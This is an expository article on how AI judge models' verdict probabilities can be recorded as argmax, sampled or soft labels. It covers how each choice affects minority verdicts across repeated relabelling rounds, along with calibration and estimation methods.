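# Argmax, sampled and soft labels from AI judges over repeated relabelling rounds

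## AI judges, three kinds of label, and relabelling rounds

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on an item. The item may be a single comment, with the verdicts "acceptable" and "harmful", or a pair of chatbot answers, with the verdicts "A is better" and "B is better". *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) calls the first pointwise evaluation and the second pairwise comparison. Developers use judges to filter content, score other models and produce training labels, largely because judges cost less than human annotators. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much.

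An AI judge assigns a probability to each allowed verdict. Whoever builds the dataset can record the most likely verdict (an argmax label), draw one at random according to those probabilities (a sampled label), or keep the probabilities themselves (a soft label). The choice matters more when a model trained on the labels becomes the judge for the next dataset, because the labelling method used in one round then affects the labels in later rounds.

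### From logits to a verdict distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

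$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, $q_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter: adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

For a judge, the relevant options are the tokens that express a verdict. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of content-safety models from Google that answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks a policy. It computes the probability of a violation from the likelihoods of those two tokens alone, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one gives the verdict distribution.

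An AI judge might give a borderline comment on a discussion site, such as a sarcastic remark about another user, a logit for "acceptable" that is 0.85 higher than its logit for "harmful". At temperature 1, the softmax turns that gap into probabilities of 0.70 for "acceptable" and 0.30 for "harmful". "Harmful" is then the minority verdict on this comment, meaning that the judge gives it some probability but does not rank it first.

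Changing the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the 70/30 split sharpens to about 84/16, and at $T = 2$ it flattens to about 60/40. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to "acceptable", and software that accepts a temperature of 0 generally picks the top token. Varying the temperature above zero changes the gap between the verdicts' probabilities but not their order. A shift from 30% to 16% can compound if every round repeats it, even if it seems tolerable in one dataset.

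### Three ways to record 70/30

The label that enters the dataset is a list of targets, one number per verdict. For the borderline comment the possibilities are these:

| Label | Target for "acceptable" | Target for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled at $T=1$, with probability 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled at $T=1$, with probability 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An argmax label (also called a hard label) records the most likely verdict as if it were certain. A sampled label has the same format, so readers cannot tell from a single label which rule produced it. The difference appears only across many items or repeated draws on one item.

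Most work with AI judges has used argmax or sampled labels. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, note that researchers usually read the verdict from the judge's text, which means taking either the most likely token or a sampled one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports setting commercial judges to temperature 0 so that the verdict is deterministic once the order of the two answers is fixed. Other projects seem to sample by default. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that has three frontier models judge each case, with no explicit temperature or random seed, and keeps one valid classification per judge. This is close to a sampled label, at whatever temperature the provider applies.

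Soft labels require access to the judge's probabilities. Lee and colleagues had a judge compare two texts, then applied a softmax to its log-probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" to get labels such as [0.6, 0.4]. They ran each comparison twice with the texts in swapped order and averaged the results, since judges tend to favour one position. They preferred soft labels to hard, all-or-nothing ones because soft labels convey more information. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early project that trained a chatbot on another model's verdicts about harmfulness, found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the judge answered directly. The comparison was qualitative and the models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to take soft labels seriously but not strong evidence for them.

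*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats binary preference labels as random draws from an underlying probability, so the average of many sampled labels estimates the soft label. For the borderline comment, the estimate would be 0.70, give or take about 0.14 with ten draws or about 0.05 with a hundred. Most datasets hold one draw per item. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call such a verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the judge's continuous score.

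Argmax labels discard the same kind of detail. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two judges whose most likely score is 4, where one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. With two verdicts, comments at 0.70 and 0.99 get the same argmax label.

### What the labels ask of a student

The student is the model that learns from the judge's labels. Its training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far its own probabilities are from the targets. The usual choice for labels of this kind is cross-entropy:

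$$L(y, q) = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the target for verdict $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability the student gives it. (The figures below use natural logarithms.)

With the soft label, the loss on the borderline comment is lowest, at 0.61, when the student gives exactly 0.70 and 0.30. An overconfident student that gave "acceptable" 0.99 would have a loss of about 1.39. With the argmax label, only the first term remains, and the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "acceptable" rises towards 1. A student that matched the judge's 0.70 exactly would still have a loss of 0.36, and further training would push its probability above the judge's.

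A single sampled label pushes the student just as strongly towards certainty, on whichever verdict was drawn. Averaged over many draws, the loss is $-0.7\log q_{\text{acceptable}} - 0.3\log q_{\text{harmful}}$, which is the soft-label loss. The two forms therefore have the same target in expectation, but sampled labels add noise. This noise matters more for a student that memorises each comment separately, and so learns whichever label was drawn, than for one that treats similar comments alike and averages over the draws.

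Lee and colleagues trained their student with this loss and called this a form of distillation. Hinton and colleagues used that term for transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one through the large model's output probabilities.

### One relabelling round

A relabelling round closes the loop between judge and student:

1. The current judge reads every item and produces a verdict distribution for each.
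2. A fixed rule (argmax, sampling at a stated temperature, or keeping the distribution) turns each distribution into a label.
3. The developers train a student on those labels by minimising cross-entropy.
4. The student becomes the judge, and its distributions are the starting point for the next round.

The original judge's probabilities affect the second round only through the labels and whatever the student had already learned. If the student fits its labels perfectly, the argmax rule raises the comment's probability from 0.70 to 1.00, so the next judge's output no longer shows any uncertainty. Under the soft rule, the probability stays at 0.70. Under sampling, it depends on the draw and on how much the student pools across similar comments. These are limiting cases, because real students do not fit perfectly and developers can also add fresh human labels.

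Similar loops already exist. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys judge models that learn from their own evaluations without human supervision. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter judge that compares answers about images over four rounds. In each round, the previous judge produced several verdicts, with written reasoning, on pairs of answers. The team kept the verdicts that picked the better answer regardless of the order in which the pair appeared, and fine-tuned the judge on them. Accuracy on one benchmark, VL-RewardBench, rose from 0.383 before the first round to 0.538 after the fourth, with a dip in the third.

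That result does not carry over easily to borderline comments. Lin and colleagues had an expected answer for each pair before the judge saw it. For open-ended questions they inserted errors into one of the two answers, and for closed questions they paired the model's majority answer with a different one. A minority verdict on such a pair is usually a mistake, so filtering it out helps. A contested comment has no such expected answer, so nothing outside the loop determines whether the 0.30 should be kept.

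### Two things that can be lost

An AI judge might give every comment in a collection of 1,000 a probability of 0.70 for "acceptable" and 0.30 for "harmful". In a second collection of the same size, it might give 700 comments a probability of 1 for "acceptable" and the other 300 a probability of 1 for "harmful".

Argmax labels contain no "harmful" verdicts for the first collection and 300 for the second. Sampled labels contain about 300 for each, though the count for the first would typically vary by about 14. Sampling therefore preserves the share of harmful verdicts, but it makes the two collections look alike, with about 700 comments marked acceptable, about 300 marked harmful, and none marked borderline. Soft labels preserve both the share of harmful verdicts and the difference between the collections.

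A labelling rule can therefore lose the minority verdict's share of the whole dataset, and can also lose information about which items are contested. Which loss matters more depends on how the labels are used. Estimating how much harmful material a site carries requires the share. A moderation team that sends doubtful comments to human reviewers needs to know which comments are doubtful, and a correct total helps little with that.

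Neither kind of knowledge guarantees the other. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a version of this when they tested how well models predict disagreement among people over hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. If a share $p$ of annotators votes "positive" on an item, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$. This is 0 when they all agree, 0.21 for a 70/30 split and 0.25 at most. Their first measure correlates the predicted variances with the human ones across items, so a model scores well by finding the contested items. Their second measure averages the gap between the predicted and actual shares across items.

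They illustrate the difference with two items on which 33% and 40% of people vote "positive". A model that predicts 40% and 33% is seven points off on each, but it picks the wrong item as the more contested. A model that predicts 15% and 40% has a larger average error but gets the order right. The same example distinguishes the two losses. The first model's predictions average 36.5%, which is the true share over both items, while the second model's average 27.5%.

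### What the 0.30 stands for

The judge's probability of 0.30 that the comment is harmful could have any of three explanations. People may disagree about the comment, with about 30 readers in 100 calling it harmful. The comment may be unclear, so that without the rest of the thread it could be a joke or a threat, and any reader would hesitate. Or the judge may lack information, such as the meaning of a slang term that every regular on the site would recognise. The figure may also be a poor estimate, since judges' probabilities are often unreliable.

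There is good evidence that much human disagreement is more than carelessness. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for variation that comes from genuine disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible views. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were attributable to pure annotation error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persisted even as researchers collected more ratings.

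Human datasets often discard this variation before the data reaches any judge. The ShieldGemma team sent its data to three raters and took the majority vote, so a two-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that majority votes also hide the opinions of groups with few annotators, such as older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of mostly younger crowd workers.

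More labels can reduce the judge's uncertainty about how readers would label an item, but not the disagreement among readers. At one extreme, the judge assigns 100% probability to readers splitting 70/30 in favour of "acceptable". At the other, it assigns 100% probability to readers all agreeing, but only 70% to their agreeing on "acceptable". Both cases produce the same verdict distribution and the same entropy (the standard measure of its spread, 0.61 here). *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) shows that this entropy is exactly the sum of a part due to disagreement in the pool of annotators and a part due to the judge's uncertainty about that pool.

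Lail, of Composo AI, tested the split on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose true biases he knew. A language model estimated each die's behaviour from a description that ranged from informative to empty, and a small statistical model then combined its estimates with actual rolls. As rolls accumulated, the estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the part due to the dice themselves stayed at around 0.86. The evidence is weaker on real human disagreement. Ranking items by estimated ignorance was a better guide to where new labels would help than ranking by total entropy, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

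A soft label is also ambiguous, because the student receives the same two numbers whether the judge doesn't know the answer or readers really are split. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the label, such as the human votes already collected on similar items.

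## Obtaining a judge's verdict distribution

An argmax label takes one query at temperature 0, and a sampled label takes one query at the chosen temperature. A soft label takes more work because developers have to obtain the judge's probability for each verdict. They can read the probabilities of the verdict token, repeat the query and count the answers, ask the judge to state its probabilities, or train a small predictor on the judge's internal activations. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same comment.

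### Reading the verdict token

If the judge answers directly, its verdict distribution sits at the position where the verdict token appears. But a verdict usually has several spellings. "harmful", "Harmful" and "harmful" with a leading space are separate tokens with separate probabilities. Gulati and Wunder add up the spellings of each verdict and then rescale. For the borderline comment this gives

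$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_H} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_H} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_A} q(v)}$$

where $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and $V_H$ and $V_A$ are the sets of tokens that express "harmful" and "acceptable".

Suppose the judge puts 0.60 on "acceptable", 0.03 on "Acceptable", 0.17 on "harmful", 0.10 on "Harmful", and the remaining 0.10 on tokens that begin other replies. Adding the two spellings of each verdict gives 0.63 for "acceptable" and 0.27 for "harmful", and dividing by their total of 0.90 gives 0.70 and 0.30. Using only the lower-case spellings would have given "harmful" 0.22. Discarding the other 0.10 matters little here. If it had been 0.95, the rescaled figures would be based on only 0.05 of the judge's probability, and it would be better to fix the prompt than to trust them.

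A matching rule can also count tokens that don't express the verdict. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary that a naive rule would count as "no", including "not" and "November". In their tests, where judges checked solutions to maths problems, switching to exact matching barely changed AUROC, which measures how often a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one. The largest change was 0.0011. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A matching error that lowered every probability without changing their order, for example from 0.30 to 0.25, would leave AUROC unchanged but make every soft label wrong.

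For comparisons, averaging over both answer orders, as Lee and colleagues did, hides position bias. A judge that gives answer A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second averages 0.70, the same as a judge that gives A 0.70 in both orders. The first judge strongly favours whichever answer comes first, while the second is consistently unsure. Storing both readings preserves this difference and requires no extra judge calls.

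The kind of average also affects minority verdicts, particularly when several judges contribute. Liu and colleagues combine judges with a weighted geometric mean, which favours verdicts the judges agree on but lets one judge nearly veto a verdict by giving it a very low probability. If two equally weighted judges give "harmful" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.15, while the geometric mean is about 0.02 after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

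### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full distribution. Commercial interfaces that offer log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) typically return only the few most likely tokens at each position. Gulati and Wunder put the usual cap at 20. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the top five and attributed that limit to OpenAI's interface. The figures may reflect different interfaces or dates, so it is worth checking the provider's documentation for the exact model.

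The cap on returned tokens makes little difference for a two-way verdict. When Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores using only the top 20 tokens, AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. Both verdicts were missing from the top 20 on at most 7 of 4,883 items. The cap matters more for a long scale, because five tokens cannot cover nine possible scores and 20 cannot cover a hundred.

Access to log-probabilities can also depend on who hosts the model. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that check claims against evidence, including the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The host Xu used for the main experiments did not return log-probabilities for that model, so Xu reran it on another host. Of 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, the model gave a one-sided verdict on 72 through the first host and 57 through the second. Developers who switch hosts to get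 probabilities may therefore be measuring a slightly different judge.

### A mean score is not a soft label

Judges that grade on a scale produce a distribution over scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether the mean of this distribution is more accurate than its mode, the most likely score. They used four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The judges scored two answers separately, scored them together, or chose between them, both with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

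The mean produced the largest gains when small judges wrote out their reasoning and then chose between two answers. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, rose from 51.5% to 75.4% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared. The mean also helped when judges scored each answer separately. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer, GPT-4o's accuracy without reasoning rose from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

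Most of the gain in separate scoring seems to come from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. On those tied pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Breaking ties this way adds about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, close to the whole improvement. The less likely scores evidently carry information about slight preferences that the top score does not.

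Using distributions also brought the judges closer to human votes. On MT-Bench, where several people judged some pairs, GPT-4o's average squared distance from the human vote share fell from 0.145 with the mode to 0.097 with the mean. An average of 0.097 still means a typical error of about 31 percentage points, though some of that must come from pairs with very few votes.

A judge's mean score is not a soft label, because different verdict distributions can have the same mean. On a five-point scale, the mean is 3 whether the judge gives 100% probability to 3 or splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. The soft labels for these two cases are [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] and [0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5]. A student trained on the means would learn to treat a mediocre answer and a polarising one alike. With only two verdicts, the mean determines both probabilities. If "acceptable" counts as 0 and "harmful"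 as 1, a mean of 0.30 corresponds to a 70% probability of "acceptable" and 30% of "harmful".

Two score distributions can still be turned into a verdict distribution for a pair. One method that Wang and colleagues tested calculates how often each answer wins when one score is drawn from each distribution. If answer A always gets 3 and answer B gets 1 or 5 with equal probability, each wins half the comparisons. If both always get 3, the mean scores are unchanged, but every comparison is a tie.

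A score distribution also depends on the scale in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of dataset and model. Each range agreed best with human scores in at least one combination. If the scale changes between relabelling rounds, a shift in the verdicts may come from the prompt rather than the labels.

### What written reasoning does to the distribution

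Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that this narrows the distribution at the verdict token. They measured its standard deviation with all verdicts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Judge and task on RewardBench | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring answers separately | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between answers | 0.065 | 0.002 |
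| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers separately | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between answers | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The reason is that the verdict token's probability now depends on the particular text that came before it. The judge's full distribution is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the item, $v$ is a verdict and $r$ is one possible reasoning text. The token probability after a single reasoning text is only $p(v \mid x, r)$.

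The judge might have a 70% chance of arguing that the borderline comment is acceptable and a 30% chance of arguing that it is harmful. Once it has written its reasoning, it is almost certain to give the matching verdict, so the probability of "acceptable" at the verdict token is near 1 or near 0, never 0.70. Recording that probability is almost the same as recording a sampled label, even though it is stored as a decimal. To recover 0.70, the developers have to sample many reasoning texts and average the results.

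Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this. The judge then writes one text by choosing the most likely token at each step, and that text could belong to the 30%. The label would then be the minority verdict, even though the developers had asked for the most likely one.

In Xu's study, the narrowing was almost complete. The judges chose from four verdicts, including "conflicting" for claims with substantial evidence on both sides, and the required format put the reasoning before the verdict. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. On all 57 claims where the model wrongly took one side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token merely "transcribes" a commitment the model has already made in its reasoning.

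A near-zero probability at the verdict token is weak evidence that a judge never considered a minority verdict. In a separate test, Xu had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. Of gpt-oss-120b's 58 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, 27 came after it had listed evidence for the other side. The probability measurements come from one model in one run, but the mechanism should apply to any judge that reasons its way to a conclusion before giving a verdict.

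Xu also tried asking for a single letter as the verdict, but a short answer format does not guarantee a usable distribution. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments, and each of the other three letters had a probability below one in ten billion. Sometimes the letter was not the first token.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports the same problem. After written reasoning, the judge's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The paper notes that proper soft labels would have required several reasoning texts per comparison. It instead clamps the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so the main results use the narrower range. Without clamping, the chatbot trained on these labels learned to give more extreme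 responses.

Clamping made the labels less confident, but it couldn't recover the judge's verdict distribution. If the judge's probabilities are nearly all 0.99 or 0.01, clamping turns them into 0.60 or 0.40. An obvious case and a borderline one then get the same label, so the student learns nothing about which items are contested.

Dropping the reasoning is the remedy that takes the least compute, provided the judge is still accurate without it. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers and took the mean, removing the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges chose between two answers instead, the smaller models relied heavily on reasoning. The accuracy of one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges trained to reason at length may behave differently. If the judge does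 need to reason, averaging over several reasoning texts is safer.

### Repeating the query

Repeating the query and counting the verdicts works with any interface, and it accounts for variation in the judge's reasoning because each query samples new reasoning. The temperature has to be above zero, and its value affects the estimated distribution. A judge that answers directly and gives "harmful" a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1 would return that verdict about 23% of the time at temperature 0.7, and making more queries would not correct this. When the judge reasons first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, which makes the shift harder to predict.

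The main drawback is cost. If the true probability is $p$, the share found in $n$ independent queries has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.30$ and ten queries, the standard error is about 0.145, so an estimate of 0.20 or 0.40 would be unsurprising. The ten verdicts have a 10% chance of splitting evenly and a 5% chance of giving "harmful" a majority. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 queries per comment, or 8.4 million for a dataset of 100,000 comments.

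Rare verdicts may not appear in the sample at all. A verdict with a probability of 10% has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of not appearing in ten queries. It takes 29 queries to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Adding a small amount to every count before dividing partly fixes this. With half a count added to each of two verdicts, zero "harmful" verdicts out of ten becomes 0.5/11, or about 0.05, instead of 0. The label then no longer rules out "harmful", but a comment that no reader would ever call harmful also gets 0.05.

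The same arithmetic applies to human votes, and there is now some evidence on how many are enough. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli drew smaller sets of votes for each pair, trained a small language model on the resulting soft labels, and tested it on other pairs.

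The table compares these results with the cost of counting votes. Soft labels based on all 100 votes improved on majority-vote labels, and the last two columns give the share of that improvement achieved with each smaller number of votes. "Matching" means how close the model's probabilities came to the human vote shares. "Ranking" means how well its uncertainty tracked human disagreement across items.

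| Queries or annotators per item | Standard error for a true 0.30 | Chance of missing a 10% verdict | Matching (Kohli) | Ranking (Kohli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 73% | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 59% | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.145 | 35% | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 12% | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.5% | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators were enough for matching, while ranking needed 20 to 50. An exploratory repeat on 990 conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe showed the same pattern: ten annotators gave 96% of the improvement for matching and 83% for ranking. Kohli expects the pattern to generalise but not the exact numbers.

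These results are more encouraging than the standard errors suggest. Three votes give little information about any one item, but the model learned from 2,179 training items, and errors on similar items partly cancel out. A student trained on counted verdicts should benefit in the same way. Ten queries per item may therefore be enough to get the probabilities roughly right, but too few to find contested comments.

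A vote among ten people draws on ten points of view, but repeated queries all sample the same judge. If 30% of readers would call a comment harmful and the judge's own probability is 0.05, a thousand queries will only estimate the 0.05 more precisely.

### Stated probabilities and activation probes

A judge can also state its probabilities in words. This takes one query and no special access, but the wording of the question matters. "How confident are you in your verdict?" is about the judge's own uncertainty, while "Out of 100 readers, how many would call this harmful?" is about disagreement among people. A judge could reasonably answer "very" to the first and "30" to the second. If the soft labels are meant to represent readers, only the second answer can be used directly.

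The last method uses a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the item or the verdict from the judge's internal activations rather than its output. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct. They took the activations at the last token, after the judge had written its reasoning, and minimised the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). The probes need one pass through the judge, so they use about a tenth of the compute needed to query it ten times.

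Such a probe estimates the chance that the judge's verdict is correct, which gives a full distribution only when there are two possible verdicts. If the judge returns "acceptable" and the probe gives that verdict a 0.70 chance of being correct, the other 0.30 must belong to "harmful". With five possible scores, the probe doesn't determine how to divide the 0.30 among the other four. The meaning of the estimate also depends on the training labels. A probe trained on individual readers' votes estimates the share of readers who agree with the verdict, while one trained on majority votes estimates the chance that the majority agrees, which could be 0.99 for a comment on which readers split 70/30.

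Probes also do worse outside the setting in which they were trained. Gulati and Wunder trained theirs to spot wrong answers to maths problems. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probes caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's token probabilities did. All the probes did worse on a different set of maths problems, where the token probabilities beat them in five of six comparisons. The numerical precision and the limit on answer length also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause. A probe also requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

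### Overconfidence and recalibration

A judge's probabilities tend to be too extreme, whichever method produces them. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct, and averages the gaps. A judge that always reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points.

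Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the error in 14 models' stated confidence on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The error ranged from about 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. For GPT-4o, the error was 39 points for stated confidence, 45 for token probabilities and 47 for verdict shares across ten repeated queries.

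These figures probably overstate how bad judges are in ordinary use. Six of the 14 models scored below 50% on what should be a two-way choice, and Mistral-Nemo scored 20%. Random guessing would have scored higher, so either the pairs are misleading by design or the scoring counted some other failure as a wrong answer. In both cases, the low accuracy inflates the calibration error.

Radharapu and colleagues tested six judges, ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of answer pairs. They had trained the probes on other examples from the first two sets but on none from the last two. The table shows the lowest and highest calibration errors among the six judges, in percentage points.

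| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten repeated queries | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 12.0–19.5 | 7.1–31.1 | 3.9–9.3 |
| Objectively correct answers | 7.4–21.3 | 13.0–26.0 | 1.8–7.5 |
| JudgeBench | 10.7–26.3 | 12.4–27.6 | 4.8–13.5 |
| RewardBench | 0.7–7.8 | 3.3–25.1 | 6.7–19.0 |

Probes did well on the first three sets but worse than stated confidence on RewardBench. The paper's explanation is that RewardBench is easier. A judge whose stated confidence is always near certainty looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, while the probes were too cautious. A correction learned on hard items can therefore make the labels on easy items too soft.

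An overconfident judge's soft labels give minority verdicts too little probability from the start, and relabelling rounds can then compound the error. The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The developers collect human labels for some items, find the single temperature at which the judge's probabilities best fit those labels, and apply it to every item. If the judge gives its verdict a probability of 0.95 on items where 80% of people agree with it, the right temperature is about 2.1. That temperature lowers the borderline comment's probability from 0.70 to about 0.60.

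A single temperature can correct the judge's average confidence, but it can't identify which items are contested. With two verdicts, it doesn't change the ranking of items from most to least certain. Kohli found that, for a model trained on majority votes, this correction raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491, while training on the human vote shares brought it to 0.643.

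That result suggests retraining the judge on human distributions where they exist. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned judges with a loss based mainly on the distance between the judge's distribution and the human one, plus an optional term for the most common human label to keep training stable. They report that this matched human distributions more closely than training on the most common label alone.

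Two of the datasets Chen and colleagues used had only five annotators per item, so vote shares move in steps of 20 percentage points and a 10% minority view gets no votes 59% of the time. To keep the judge from overfitting to so few votes, they trained it against the least favourable distribution within a small distance of the observed one.

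## What the less likely verdicts teach a student model

In one round of training, sampled and soft labels push a student towards the same probability on average, while argmax labels push it towards certainty. The training loss determines how strongly each type of label pushes the student and how much noise sampling adds.

### Sampled labels are noisy soft labels

Training changes the student's logits in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit changes, sets the size and direction of each step. For cross-entropy at temperature 1, Hinton and colleagues give it as

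$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - y_k$$

or the student's probability for a verdict minus the target. On the borderline comment, let $q$ be the student's probability for "acceptable". The gradient on that logit is $q - 0.70$ with the soft label and $q - 1$ with the argmax label. With a sampled label it is $q - 1$ seven times in ten and $q$ three times in ten, which averages to $q - 0.70$ again.

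This holds for any distribution. Each target enters the cross-entropy only as a multiplier, so the loss is linear in the label, and the average loss over random labels $Y$ equals the loss on the average label:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(Y, q)] = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}[Y_k] \log q_k = L(p, q)$$

The table shows the gradient for three students. A negative number means that training raises the student's probability for "acceptable".

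| Label | Student at 0.50 | Student at 0.70 | Student at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sampled, "acceptable" drawn (70% of draws) | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sampled, "harmful" drawn (30% of draws) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Argmax | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

When a student already matches the judge's probability of 0.70 for a verdict, training on the soft label leaves that probability unchanged. Sampled labels raise it slightly 70% of the time and lower it by a larger amount 30% of the time, so the changes cancel on average. The argmax label raises it every time.

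The variance of the sampled gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.21$, whatever probability the student currently gives. Its standard deviation of 0.46 is larger than any of the soft-label gradients in the table, so for one comment the noise is larger than the signal. Averaging over 100 similar comments reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05. Drawing several verdicts per comment reduces the noise in the same way. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, with $k$ teacher responses per input, the variance of the student's parameters and predictions falls in proportion to $1/k$. If unlabelled comments are plentiful, it is probably better to use the extra judge calls on new comments, which also gives the student more text to learn from.

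Hinton and colleagues had already noted that soft labels reduce the variance of the gradient. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, proved a related result about the loss. They compared two ways of estimating a model's expected loss from a training set: with one label per item, drawn from the true class probabilities, or with those probabilities themselves. Both estimates are right on average, and the second never has the higher variance. With two verdicts, the extra variance per item is

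$$p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

The noise in the loss is zero for a student that gives both verdicts a probability of 0.50, because its loss is 0.69 whichever verdict is sampled. If the student gives one verdict 0.70, its loss is 0.36 when that verdict is sampled and 1.20 when the other is. At 0.99, the two losses are 0.01 and 4.61. The noise in the loss therefore grows with the student's confidence, even though the noise in the gradient does not.

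If the sampled labels come from a judge, the judge's distribution replaces the true probabilities, and the proof applies to how well the student imitates the judge. The judge may still be wrong about readers. Menon and colleagues cover this case with a two-part bound on the squared error. The first part is a variance that shrinks as the number of items grows. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and adding items does not reduce it.

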